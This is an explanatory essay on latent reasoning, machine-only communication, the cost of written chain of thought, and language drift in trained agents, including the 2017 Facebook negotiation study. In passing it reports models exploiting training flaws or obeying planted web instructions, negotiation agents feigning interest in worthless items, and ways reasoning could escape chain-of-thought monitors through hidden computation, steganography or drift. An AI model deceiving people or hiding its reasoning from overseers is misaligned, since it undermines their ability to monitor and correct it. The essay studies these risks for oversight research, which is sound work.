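# Efficiency pressure toward latent reasoning and machine-only communication

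## What would it mean for an AI to stop reasoning and communicating in natural language?

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text one small piece at a time. On hard problems, they usually write out intermediate steps before answering. These steps are called the chain of thought (CoT), and a person can read them because they consist mostly of ordinary sentences and notation. AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks, also mostly write to one another in text. In latent reasoning, a model instead carries its intermediate steps in the lists of numbers it computes with, and writes nothing until it has an answer. Researchers have built systems that reason this way, and others in which agents exchange lists of numbers instead of text. Many people call both "neuralese", a word that came from research on agents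 that learn their own codes.

An AI system could stop using natural language for several reasons. Generating words takes time and computing power, so a developer who trains for speed or lower cost may push a model toward shorter forms of expression. The wording may also drift away from ordinary language without any such pressure, because training rewards correct answers but not readable reasoning. Or engineers may deliberately design a model to pass numbers, rather than words, from one step to the next. These causes can produce transcripts that look equally strange, but they call for different remedies.

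### One sum, step by step

A school has 7 boxes of 12 pencils and 29 loose ones. Asked for the total, a model might write "7 × 12 = 84. 84 + 29 = 113" and then answer 113.

Before the model computes anything, software cuts the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Qwen3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, has a vocabulary of 151,669 tokens, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The model replaces each token with a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes the two main parts of each layer. Attention moves information between positions in the text, and a "multi-layer perceptron" (MLP) processes the information at each position. The list of numbers at a given layer and position is called a hidden state,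 and one run through the whole stack is called a forward pass.

At the top, the model converts the hidden state at the last position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A sampling rule picks one token, for instance by always taking the most probable. The program then appends that token to the text and runs the model again. *Understanding LLMs* describes this loop in more detail. In the pencil problem, when the text reads "7 × 12 =", the model assigns most of the probability to "84", assuming that number is a single token in the vocabulary. The program appends "84" to the text, and from then on it enters at the bottom of the stack, like the words of the question.

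The pass that produced "84" worked in numbers throughout. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* shows unusually clearly what such a pass can look like in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. To find the month six months after August, the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February, all in one pass. It holds each number as a set of positions on circles, and each circle records a remainder. For 6 + 8, the circle for division by 5 combines the remainders 1 and 3 into 4, the circle for division by 10 also gives 4, the circle for division by 2 gives 0, and together the circles pick out 14. When the researchers pushed the hidden state along these circles, the model named a different month, which is evidence that it uses the circles in its calculation. The pushes had to be many times larger than the values that occur naturally, and the researchers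 call their account incomplete. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, had already found a related shape, a helix, in three mid-sized models.

Models can also work out facts in similar steps. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and found that it internally represented Texas before answering "Austin". When they suppressed that representation and activated the one for California, the model wrote "Sacramento". Their method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the example shows that wordless two-step reasoning happens but is little evidence of how often.

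### Why the model writes "84" at all

A single pass has limited serial depth, the number of computing steps that can happen one after another. It has a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only what the layers below it have finished. Goodfire's adder is in layer 18. If the model computed the product 84 only above that layer, the adder could not use it in the same pass. Once the model has written "84", the number enters the next pass at the first layer, so the adder can use it. A strong model may well do the pencil sum in one pass, but a calculation with several hundred dependent steps would need more layers than the model has.

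Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, conclude that in transformers, the design behind nearly all leading language models, information can get from later layers back to earlier ones only through the chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) states this limit mathematically. Without a chain of thought, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision can solve only problems in AC⁰, roughly those that circuits with a fixed number of stages can solve. With T written steps, it can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit of size T can solve. The theorem covers what a transformer could compute with some setting of its weights, which training won't necessarily find.

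Hidden states, as well as text, carry information from one step to the next. When the model works on the token after "84", attention can read the hidden states at every earlier position, including results that the model computed there and never wrote down. But attention cannot carry a result down to an earlier layer. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) describes the possible moves as "up", to the next layer, and "right", to a later position; only a token leads back "down". So the model can do a good deal of unwritten calculation alongside a long text, but no chain within that calculation can be longer than one pass is deep. A commenter on *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, an essay from the research group Aether, similarly notes that hidden thinking can span the whole trace, provided it stays shallow.

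In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) emphasize the tokens instead, calling them the sole carrier of information between passes. Software does store the earlier hidden states in a "KV cache", but only to avoid recomputing them all from the tokens. The two descriptions are compatible, because the text so far determines the hidden states without displaying them. Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person in a room who loses all memory every ten seconds and may add one word to a whiteboard each time. Such a person would write down results without the working behind them, and might well start using a private shorthand.

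### Degrees of departure

Private shorthand is a mild departure from ordinary language. The table below lists the main ways a model's reasoning could move away from ordinary language and shows how the pencil sum might look in each. The last column follows a 2026 proposal from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, for counting how much serial computation a system can do out of sight.

| Form | The pencil sum | Longest hidden chain of computation |
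|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought | "7 boxes of 12 make 84, and 29 more make 113" | one pass |
| Terse text | "7·12=84 +29 → 113" | one pass |
| Text with drifted meanings | "94 + 39 = 123", where every number stands for one ten lower | one pass |
| Reserved symbols | "C AE F A" | one pass for each symbol, added together |
| Continuous thoughts | a few lists of several thousand numbers each | one pass for each thought, added together |
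| Numerical messages between agents | one agent sends such a list to another | the longest chain of such exchanges, across all the agents |

The code in the third row comes from Levy and colleagues, who imagine a program that computes the Catalan numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42) but writes them as 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. It adds ten whenever it writes a number and subtracts ten whenever it reads one, so it works just as well. Anyone who takes the figures at face value will be misled. The line in the table even looks like an arithmetic error, since 94 + 39 is 133. *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs*, a taxonomy on the forum LessWrong, classes compressed sentences, mixed languages, jargon and invented language as "linguistic drift". It distinguishes drift from steganography, in which the text reads normally but carries a second meaning, and suggests that people stop calling drift neuralese or steganography.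 This advice is useful for thinking about efficiency, because a model's language can drift a long way without the model gaining any serial depth.

Reserved symbols are harder to classify. In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) gave models a new vocabulary of initially meaningless tokens. During part of the training, the answer could draw on these symbols but not on a written chain of thought, so anything useful in the written reasoning had to pass through the symbols. In their illustration, a car drives out at 60 km/h, rests for half an hour and returns at 80 km/h, taking four hours in all. Ordinary reasoning takes eight written steps to find the one-way distance of 120 km, while the trained model emits thirteen symbols, beginning "C AE F A", and gives the same answer. In their tests, the method used up to 11.6 times fewer reasoning tokens at comparable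 performance. The researchers deliberately moved the reasoning out of natural language to make it more efficient. Redwood counts such symbols as hidden computation because the model did not learn their meanings from human text. It also considers a looser rule under which any narrow channel of discrete tokens would count as a readable point, which would make the symbols no worse than English.

With continuous thoughts, the model uses the hidden state at the end of one pass directly as the next input, rather than first reducing it to a token. Coconut, a system from Meta, works this way. A looped transformer instead adds depth by running some of its layers several times before each token, and it can still write readable text. In *Reasoning Beyond Language*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction between "horizontal" methods, which add thoughts along the sequence, and "vertical"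 ones, which add computation at each token. When two agents exchange hidden states, the hidden computation continues from one machine to the next. It can also continue across tasks if a memory stores these states, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues find no bound on the hidden depth behind an item that a model has repeatedly read, processed and stored again.

### Counting the steps between words

The AI safety researcher Fabien Roger has proposed where on this scale a system stops reasoning in text. Roger's *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text to store intermediate thoughts*, which accompanied a prediction market on that question, counts a system as reasoning in text if it meets two conditions. It must have text bottlenecks, meaning that while it generates an answer, no path of more than 100,000 serial operations runs without passing through a format that at least some human readers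 can understand and whose categories mostly correspond to words or pieces of words. It must also have long thoughts, meaning at least a million serial operations per answer. Only heavy operations such as matrix multiplications count. The text need not be a faithful account of the reasoning.

Current practice is far from that limit. The largest Qwen3 model, Qwen3-235B, has 94 layers. The Aether essay counts five heavy operations in each layer, three in attention and two in the MLP, so one pass takes 94 × 5 = 470 operations. (Roger counts four per layer, which would make it 376.) As long as the model writes text, each token resets the count, so the longest hidden path stays at about 470 operations regardless of the answer's length. Attention to earlier positions doesn't lengthen the path, because each read uses a layer. Summed across tokens, the operations reach Roger's million after about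 2,130 tokens, an ordinary length for written reasoning.

Suppose engineers altered the same model to feed its hidden states back in place of tokens. The operations in successive passes would then add up, reaching 99,640 after 212 thoughts in a row and crossing Roger's limit of 100,000 on the 213th. The Aether essay argues that this limit is too generous, since a system could stay below it and still differ greatly from anything now in use. It sets the limit at 10,000, which the altered model would cross on the 22nd thought.

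A "heavy operation" is a rough unit, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues offer a stricter one. They break the network's arithmetic into elementary steps with at most two inputs each, so adding n numbers takes about log₂ n steps in sequence. Their measure is the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function as the network. Nobody can find that circuit for a large network, so they report upper bounds. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the bound is 11,322 + 20 · log₂ T, where T is the length of the text in tokens. Doubling the text adds only 20 steps, and at the model's maximum length the bound is 11,662. A hundred continuous thoughts would raise it to more than a million. Among open models with an ordinary chain of thought, Redwood found none above 17,000 on a close variant of this measure.

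Roger and Redwood disagree about text that has drifted from ordinary language. Under Roger's definition, a dialect that no human can follow fails the test. Redwood counts tokens as readable points, however garbled they become, if the model learned them from human text and nobody has since rebuilt it to treat them as some other kind of data. Redwood chose this rule so that a company can work out the figure before training starts, but the rule also means that a low figure does not guarantee that anyone can follow what the model writes.

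People who debug and supervise these systems need to be able to follow the chain of thought. Users and developers read it to find out why a model ignored an instruction, and companies run automated monitors over it. Korbak and colleagues report that models which exploit flaws in their training tasks, or fall for instructions planted on a web page, often write so explicitly, for example "Let's hack". Monitorability is how well an observer can predict or detect such behaviour from what is visible. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures two parts of it, legibility (whether a reader can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains the reasoning that mattered). Coverage is never complete, because a harmful step that needs little computation can fit inside a single pass. In a model with text bottlenecks, some of a long plan has to pass through the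 written tokens, whereas a model with continuous thoughts can complete the plan without writing any of it. Redwood judges that techniques for reading hidden states directly are not mature enough to replace reading the chain of thought. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra already has a substantially less monitorable chain of thought than its predecessors, for reasons that remain unclear.

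## Why would saving time and computation favour something other than words?

The argument from efficiency rests on three main claims. First, a token carries very little information compared with the hidden state behind it. Second, tokens are slow and expensive to produce because a model has to write them one after another. Third, written steps help mainly by adding serial depth, which a network could also get by feeding numbers back into itself. A model that skipped the words should therefore reach the same answers sooner and for less money. Each claim has some merit, but the most quoted one, about information, is the weakest.

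### How much can a token carry?

A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂(100,000), or about 16.6, bits. A hidden state of 4,096 16-bit numbers has room for 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits, about 3,900 times as much. The forecasting scenario *AI 2027* made the comparison well known. It estimated that feeding hidden states back into the model could transmit over 1,000 times more information, as quoted in the Alignment Forum post *An idea for avoiding neuralese architectures*. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) gives a ratio of about 2,700 for a model with a narrower hidden state.

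The arithmetic is right, but these capacities are only upper limits. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tools Need Not Speak in Text*, give a more careful condition: a vector can carry more than a token if d × log₂ B > log₂ V, where V is the vocabulary size, d is the number of coordinates that effectively carry information, and B is the number of values a reader can tell apart in each. Ten coordinates with four distinguishable values each would give 20 bits, so a vector very probably can carry more than a token. But the factor of 3,900 assumes that every coordinate and every bit is usable.

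Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how much of a vector's capacity a real model can use. They kept the weights of Llama 3.1 8B fixed and adjusted a single input vector of 4,096 numbers until the model could reproduce a chosen text from it. One vector was enough for 1,568 tokens of prose at 99% accuracy. Some of that accuracy came from the model's ability to predict the next word, so they also calculated how much uncertainty the vector removed. It removed about 4,870 bits, which is 7% of the theoretical capacity but nearly 300 times what one token can hold.

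Even those bits were of little use except for reproducing the text. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) required perfect reproduction and still fit about 1,440 tokens into one vector on average. But when they placed such a vector in front of the original text, the model did somewhat worse on multiple-choice questions, and its performance collapsed almost entirely when it had to generate answers. They concluded that the vector steers the model into reproducing the text without giving it information it can use flexibly. Each vector also needed its own optimisation run, which a model cannot carry out while it is reasoning.

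A model doesn't automatically learn to use a wide channel for useful reasoning during training. In *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026) gave the small model GPT-2 a series of continuous thoughts and trained it on school maths problems, rewarding only the final answer. It did no better than a version with no intermediate reasoning. The training signal reached the first thought but faded over the later ones.

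Text also carries much less information than it could. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured the entropy of more than a million reasoning tokens that Qwen3-8B produced while solving competition maths problems. Entropy here means how uncertain the model was about each token before choosing it. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and only a fifth exceeded 0.672. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual in machine learning, four-fifths of the tokens carried less than about one bit each, out of a possible 17. The uncertain tokens were often words such as "however" and "suppose", where the reasoning could go in several directions.

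Some of this is surely waste, but a model that was short of bandwidth might be expected to use more than one bit in seventeen. Predictable tokens can also be necessary. In the pencil sum, "84" is nearly certain once the model has written "7 × 12 =", so it conveys almost no information in this sense, yet writing it makes the product available to the first layer of the next pass. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which deleting individual low-entropy tokens sharply reduced performance, and finds no agreement on what low entropy in a reasoning trace means. Readers seem to need some redundancy as well. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) calculates that the information an agent had to remember in one benchmark would fit in 7 to 17 tokens, but the agent's written memories, with one line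 for each item, took about twenty tokens per item.

The comparison also leaves out the stored results that later passes read directly from earlier positions. According to figures in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026), Llama 3 8B stores 131,072 bytes per token. That is about a million bits, or sixteen times the size of the hidden state in the original comparison. The 16.6-bit bottleneck applies only to results that must pass from late layers back to early ones.

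*13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* raises a different objection, that the vocabulary might divide the space of hidden states into just the categories that matter, so that only superfluous information is lost. The essay replies, following the researcher Eric Drexler, that it would be strange if the best language for machines that can use rich vectors consisted of symbols for "mouth noises". This is a fair reason to doubt that English is optimal, but neither it nor the factor of 3,900 establishes how much better the alternative would be.

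### Why long answers are slow and expensive

The argument from efficiency is stronger. A model can read a long prompt in parallel because all of its tokens already exist, but it has to write one token at a time because each new token depends on the one before. Ma and Patterson (2026) explain in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that, for every token, the hardware has to fetch the model's weights (the billions of numbers set in training) and the stored results for all the text so far from memory, which takes far longer than the arithmetic.

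Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, puts this into a formula for short texts on a single chip:

time per token = max(p × N / B, 2 × N × b / C)

The first term is the time to read N weights of p bytes each at a memory speed of B bytes per second. The second is the time to do the arithmetic, at C operations per second, when the chip serves b users at once. Singh lists Nvidia's H100 chip at 3.35 trillion bytes and 989.5 trillion operations per second. For a model with 8 billion weights of two bytes each, reading takes 4.8 milliseconds and the arithmetic for one user takes 0.016 milliseconds. Ten thousand tokens of reasoning would take at least 48 seconds, and the arithmetic units would be idle for more than 99% of that time.

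Companies avoid most of this waste by serving many users together. On these figures, about 295 users can share each reading of the weights before arithmetic becomes the limit. The cost per token falls sharply, but nobody's answer arrives sooner. Sharing also works less well for long texts, because each user has a separate store of earlier results. With 30 users on the same 8-billion-weight model, the combined stores are larger than the weights once each user has about 4,000 tokens. From then on, most of the data read is data that users can't share, and the amount grows with every token.

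Extra chips can speed up generation, but only to a point, because they have to wait for messages from one another. In a simplified version of Erdil's model, the fastest possible arrangement costs about three times as much per token as the cheapest one. Getting an answer any faster requires fewer steps in sequence, which needn't mean giving up words. Diffusion models, for example, draft all the tokens at once and then refine them over several rounds. Ma and Patterson note that these models mainly need more arithmetic, which is relatively easy to supply.

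Customers pay for this reasoning even when they can't see it. In OpenAI's *Flagship models*, a price list from November 2026, GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, hidden reasoning counts as output, and a response may use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. Ten thousand would cost 50 cents on Astra. Laurent (2026), in *Reasoning Tokens and Thinking Budgets*, finds that Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek also charge the full output rate for reasoning.

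Customers also pay more for speed. OpenAI's product page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a fast mode at double the normal rate and half-price processing for customers who can wait. CloudZero, a company that helps businesses track their cloud costs, says the fast mode is up to 2.5 times as fast. The product page also lists higher rates for prompts above 272,000 input tokens, including a 50% increase in the output price.

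Some large companies have reportedly begun to ration their use of AI. In June 2026, TechTalks' *Why LLMs should stop thinking out loud (and what comes after chain-of-thought)* reported that Uber had used up its AI budget for the year within months, and that Meta had capped its internal spending. The article attributes much of the bill to written reasoning but gives no figure for its share, and the documents and tool results that agents read also add heavily to the cost. The reports show that buyers care about the total, but not how much of it a wordless model would save. Sellers have mixed incentives, since a company that charges by the token earns less from a shorter chain of thought unless it wins more customers or raises its price.

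### When would fewer steps be cheaper?

Latent reasoning saves computation only if

number of latent steps × cost per latent step < number of tokens × cost per token.

A continuous thought still takes a full forward pass, skipping only the conversion into a probability for each word. In Llama 3.1 8B, that conversion uses about 525 million of the 8 billion weights. In a looped model, every extra round adds computation, and the repeated layers usually have to be read from memory again because they are too big to keep on the chip between rounds. Erdil puts one layer of Llama 2 70B at about 1.75 gigabytes, compared with 50 megabytes of fast on-chip memory.

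The figures below are invented for illustration. One unit is the computation used in one ordinary forward pass, and all three methods are assumed to reach the same answer.

| Method | Steps | Cost per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 400 tokens | 1 | 400 |
| Continuous thoughts | 50 thoughts | 1 | 50 |
| Looped latent reasoning | 150 thoughts | 4 | 600 |

Continuous thoughts use far fewer units than the written version here because each one replaces eight tokens. The looped model uses more, even though it takes fewer than half as many steps, because each step uses four units. It would have to finish in fewer than 100 steps to use less than the written version. Shorter English can also satisfy the inequality. If the model could solve the problem in 45 terse tokens, it would use fewer units than either alternative while still reasoning in text.

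The size of the saving also depends on whether it is measured in tokens, time or money. Liu and colleagues built a system that compresses the web pages an agent retrieves into a few vectors. The agent's token use fell by 70% to 89%, but its running time fell by only 24% to 56%. On one set of questions, input tokens fell by 88%, output tokens by 58% and time by about a third. One likely reason is that most of the removed tokens were input, which a model processes quickly because it handles them in parallel. The compressor also takes time to run.

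A model by itself can't act on this inequality. Training an ordinary transformer for speed can make it write less or do more work within each pass, but it can't make the model produce continuous thoughts, because engineers have to build the channel that carries them. Efficiency gives engineers a reason to build it.

### What written steps add

If tokens are so expensive, a model needs a good reason to write them. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, work out what a transformer gains from different numbers of written steps. Without any, the limit is a class called TC⁰. It is somewhat wider than AC⁰, the limit for fixed numerical precision, because its circuits can also take majority votes. (Here precision grows slowly with the length of the text.)

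In a shell game with five cups, someone hides a ball under one cup and swaps pairs of cups n times, and the player has to say where the ball ends up. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, this problem lies outside the class TC⁰, and no transformer with a fixed number of layers can answer correctly for every n in a single pass. The task is easy if the model writes down the ball's position after each swap, because each pass then has to deal with only one more swap.

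How much the steps help depends on how their number grows with n, the length of the input:

- With about log n steps, the model gains little. An input of 1,000 tokens would allow around ten, and under standard conjectures that is too few to decide whether one point in a network of one-way links can be reached from another.
- With about n steps, it can follow any process that has a fixed number of states, including the shell game.
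- With about n² steps, it can solve the network problem.
- With any polynomial number of steps, it can solve exactly the problems in P, those that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

The proof has the transformer imitate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each written token records one move of the machine. A later pass reads a given place on the tape by using attention to look up what the machine last wrote there. The construction needs an idealised form of attention and a slight change to the standard architecture, whereas the limits on what transformers can do hold without these assumptions. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a more recent overview, also reports that essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰, and that transformers with unlimited chain-of-thought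 steps can imitate any Turing machine.

Hidden states fed back as input could play the same part as the English words in a chain of thought. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that a looped transformer, which reuses its hidden states in this way, can carry out any deterministic computation that a chain of thought can, in the same number of iterations.

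For some problems, looping takes far fewer iterations than writing out steps. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that about log n rounds of looping are enough to solve the network problem, while about log n written steps are not, under standard conjectures. A familiar parallel method shows how looping can do this. It first finds every pair of points joined by at most one link, then uses those results to find every pair within two links, then four, then eight. Ten rounds cover paths of up to 1,024 links.

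A round takes more computation than a token, though, because it updates every position in the input at once, while a written step adds a single position. For an input of 5,000 tokens, ten rounds make 50,000 updates, which takes roughly as much arithmetic as writing 50,000 tokens. Chips can do each round's updates in parallel, so for this kind of problem, looping may finish much sooner even if it uses more computation in total.

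### Training, serving and the cost of a right answer

The comparison so far has covered the cost of serving, which means running a finished model. Erdil writes that total spending on serving has grown to rival or exceed the cost of training, which makes savings there attractive. But a developer has to pay for the new design first, and recurrent models are harder to train in parallel. *13 Arguments* points out that retraining a model to use continuous representations might cost more than a slight gain in serving would save.

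Suppose retraining costs $10 million, and the new model replaces 400 reasoning tokens with 50 thoughts that each cost as much as a token. At Astra's output price, the 350 steps saved are worth 1.75 cents per answer, so the developer breaks even after about 570 million answers. The true break-even point would be later, because the price includes the company's margin. A popular assistant might get there quickly, and a specialised model might never do so. Cheaper reasoning would also reduce the cost of the reinforcement learning stage of training, in which a model practises by generating its own answers.

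Accuracy can change the result again. If written reasoning takes 400 units per attempt and is right 80% of the time, it needs 400 / 0.8 = 500 units on average per correct answer, provided that the user can spot mistakes and each retry has the same chance of success. A latent method that takes 320 units but is right only 60% of the time needs 533, so it uses more per correct answer despite saving 20% per attempt. The method with 50 thoughts would still use far less at that accuracy, at 83 units per correct answer. Where users can't spot mistakes, retrying doesn't help, and the extra mistakes may matter much more than the tokens used.

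## Why did negotiating agents trained on English stop writing English?

AI agents drifted away from English long before companies sold reasoning by the token. In the best-known case, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues at Facebook AI Research tried to build programs that could bargain with people (*Deal or No Deal?*, 2017). In some early runs, the agents stopped writing normal English. Newspapers turned this into a story about machines inventing a faster secret language. Most of that story is now discredited, but people still repeat the claim that the agents abandoned English for efficiency.

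### Bargaining over books, hats and balls

Two players see the same five to seven items, a mix of books, hats and balls, and have to agree on who gets what. Each player has a private list of item values that makes the whole pile worth 10 points. In one game with three books, three hats and a ball, the books were worth 2 points each to the human and the hats 2 each to the agent. Each player valued every other item at 1 point. The human took the books for 6 points and the agent took the rest for 7. Both players score zero if they report different deals at the end or give up after ten turns.

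Lewis and colleagues paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to play against one another and collected 5,808 dialogues. People reached a deal in 80% of them and scored 6.0 points on average. The researchers then trained a small neural network to imitate the dialogues by predicting each next word and, at the end, the agreed split. It wrote fluent English but bargained badly because it compromised too readily.

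To improve its bargaining, the researchers used reinforcement learning. The agent played against another copy of the network, and after each game the training rule adjusted the probability of every word the agent had written, according to

credit for a word = 0.95^k × (score − average score),

where k is the number of words from there to the end of the dialogue. A better-than-average deal therefore made all of the agent's words more likely, whether or not they had helped.

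The researchers also tried having the agent plan during play. Before each turn, it drafted ten possible messages, simulated the rest of the conversation five times for each one, and sent the message with the best expected score. The table below lists the agent's average score first and its opponent's second, with failed negotiations counted as zero.

| Method | Against the imitation agent | Against people | Deals reached with people |
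|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 to 5.5 | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 to 4.2 | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Planning | 7.3 to 5.1 | 5.2 to 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Both | 8.3 to 4.2 | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% |

The agent with both improvements beat its human partners on average, but many of them walked away. It tended to rephrase the same demand every turn, which worked much better on the imitation agent than on people. Some agents also pretended to want a worthless item so they could "concede" it later.

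All the agents in the table wrote recognisable English because Lewis and colleagues took two precautions. They found that the language diverged from English when both players kept learning, so they trained only one and kept the other fixed as the imitation-trained model. They also gave the learning agent one update on the human dialogues after every four updates for reward.

Freezing the partner helps because a partner trained only on human usage is more likely to misunderstand an odd message, and both players can lose the deal as a result. A partner that is still learning can adapt to the message instead. Suppose an agent writes "hat hat hat" in a game that goes well. The training rule makes both that phrase and the partner's response more likely. After enough games, the phrase may reliably mean "I want three hats", but only to these two agents.

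### The shutdown story

When Facebook announced the research in June 2017, it said it had frozen one model because otherwise "the agents developed their own language for negotiating". A month later, the magazine Fast Co. Design printed some of the dialogue, which the fact-checking site Snopes reproduces. One agent, Bob, wrote "I can can I I everything else". The other, Alice, replied "Balls have zero to me to me" and went on repeating "to me". The magazine said the software got the best deal with more "speed and efficiency" than a person could.

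By the end of July, the press was covering the story as an emergency. International Business Times' *Facebook shuts down AI experiment* reported that the software had learned "a quicker way to communicate". On 1 August, The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) mocked the coverage, including a question in The Sun about whether machines were taking over and an Australian broadcaster's talk of an "artificial intelligence emergency".

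Mike Lewis, the study's lead author, told Snopes that there had been no panic and that the project was continuing. The group wanted bots that could talk to people, so it stopped the runs that produced unusable English and changed the training. Lewis said those runs had rewarded the agents for achieving their goal, not for using good English. Dhruv Batra, a co-author, had given Fast Co. Design the same explanation: "There was no reward to sticking to English language." Batra compared the result to human shorthand, in which saying "the" five times might mean five copies of an item, but neither researcher described a reward for being quick.

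The efficiency explanation still circulates. Kahn's *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (2026) corrects the shutdown story but says that the bots arrived at a private language because it was the most efficient way to negotiate. The published training method gives this little support. The agents were scored only on points, although the factor of 0.95 slightly favours reaching a good deal sooner, because it reduces the credit for words written long before the end. But when Lewis and colleagues tested their agents with people, the agent with both improvements averaged 7.2 turns, compared with 5.3 for the imitation agent. Alice's repeated "to me" hardly suggests an economical code either.

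Kahn writes mainly about Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that caused similar alarm in early 2026, when some agents appeared to ask for private channels. Those agents were finished products and weren't learning from their exchanges, so no reward could have pushed them away from English as they talked. Kahn thinks they were more likely imitating science fiction and human users of sites like Reddit. Batra points out that the agents' training text probably included press coverage of the 2017 experiment.

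### Why rewarding success leaves the wording free

A reward based only on the outcome of a negotiation does not favor English over other ways of matching words to items. If both agents swapped the words "hat" and "ball" whenever they wrote or read them, every deal and every score would stay the same. The three item words can be matched to the three items in six ways, and all six earn the same reward, though only one is English. With ten words and ten items, there are more than 3.6 million ways.

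Agents trained on English start out using it as people do, so something has to move them away from that. This can happen by accident, because training reinforces odd words that happen to appear in successful games. A private convention may also help the pair a little. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, write that agents trained only to complete a task "have no incentive to preserve the initial language structure".

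Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove a version of this claim for a single model that writes out its reasoning and earns a reward only for the right answer. They define language drift as

LD(π) = average over questions x of KL(P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x)),

where P is the distribution of human reasoning and answers, π is the model's, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how poorly one probability distribution stands in for another. It is zero when the two are identical. They prove that drift can grow without limit during training even if the expected reward never falls, since the reasoning can change in any way that leaves the answers as good as before. If the model is instead learning to imitate a fixed set of texts, the drift has a finite limit.

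The theorem describes what reward training permits, which may be very different from what it usually does. Sullivan and Koller themselves cite evidence that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model.

### What happens to the messages

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, built a game in which they could measure the drift. One agent translates a French picture caption into English, and a second agent, seeing only the English, translates it into German. Both start out as competent translators. Both then continue to learn, and the first agent earns a higher reward when the second assigns a higher probability to the correct German sentence. This reward does not depend on whether the English is correct.

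The table gives the results in BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with a human translation.

| Training | English message | Final German |
|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Only the second agent learns | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both learn from the German alone | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Added reward for likely English | 23.60 | 27.67 |
| Added rewards for likely English and for matching the picture | 24.75 | 28.08 |

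When both agents learned from the German alone, the German score rose by about 8 points and the English score fell by more than half. One message had "a old teaching" for "an old man", yet the second agent still produced a German phrase for an older man. Another pair used "punk" to mean a child in 15 of the 35 captions where the human version had "child". No training text connected the two words, so the agents must have settled on this meaning during the game.

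Training only the second agent caused no drift and still achieved about three-quarters of the improvement in German, raising the score from 16.30 to 22.37. The agents with the best results kept most of their English. Lee and colleagues trained them by adding two terms to the reward, the log-probability of the message under a separate English language model and a measure of how well the message matched the picture. Rewarding fluent English alone wasn't enough to preserve the meaning, because a fluent sentence can still be about something else.

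Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, distinguish three kinds of drift. In their game, a speaker describes one of two pictures and a listener has to pick the right one.

- **Structural drift** affects grammar and fluency. One speaker produced "it is camping camping" and kept repeating the last word.
- **Semantic drift** changes what words mean. Another speaker sometimes used "tree" for the ground.
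- **Pragmatic drift** changes what a listener takes from a sentence that is both fluent and true. One speaker wrote "Mike has a hat" when this was true of both pictures. A person could only guess, but the listener that had trained with the speaker chose correctly.

The researchers showed that pragmatic drift can happen without the other two kinds of drift. They restricted a speaker to captions people had written for the target picture, so its English was always correct. When only the part that chose among captions was learning, people picked the right picture 92% of the time and the trained listener 88%. When the networks both agents used to process the pictures were also learning, the listener's accuracy rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%. A monitor that checked only whether the messages were good English would have missed this drift.

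### Penalising distance from a reference model

A common remedy is to keep a copy of the model from before reward training and penalise the agent for moving away from it. In its usual form, the agent maximises

average reward − β × average of ln[π(m) / π_ref(m)].

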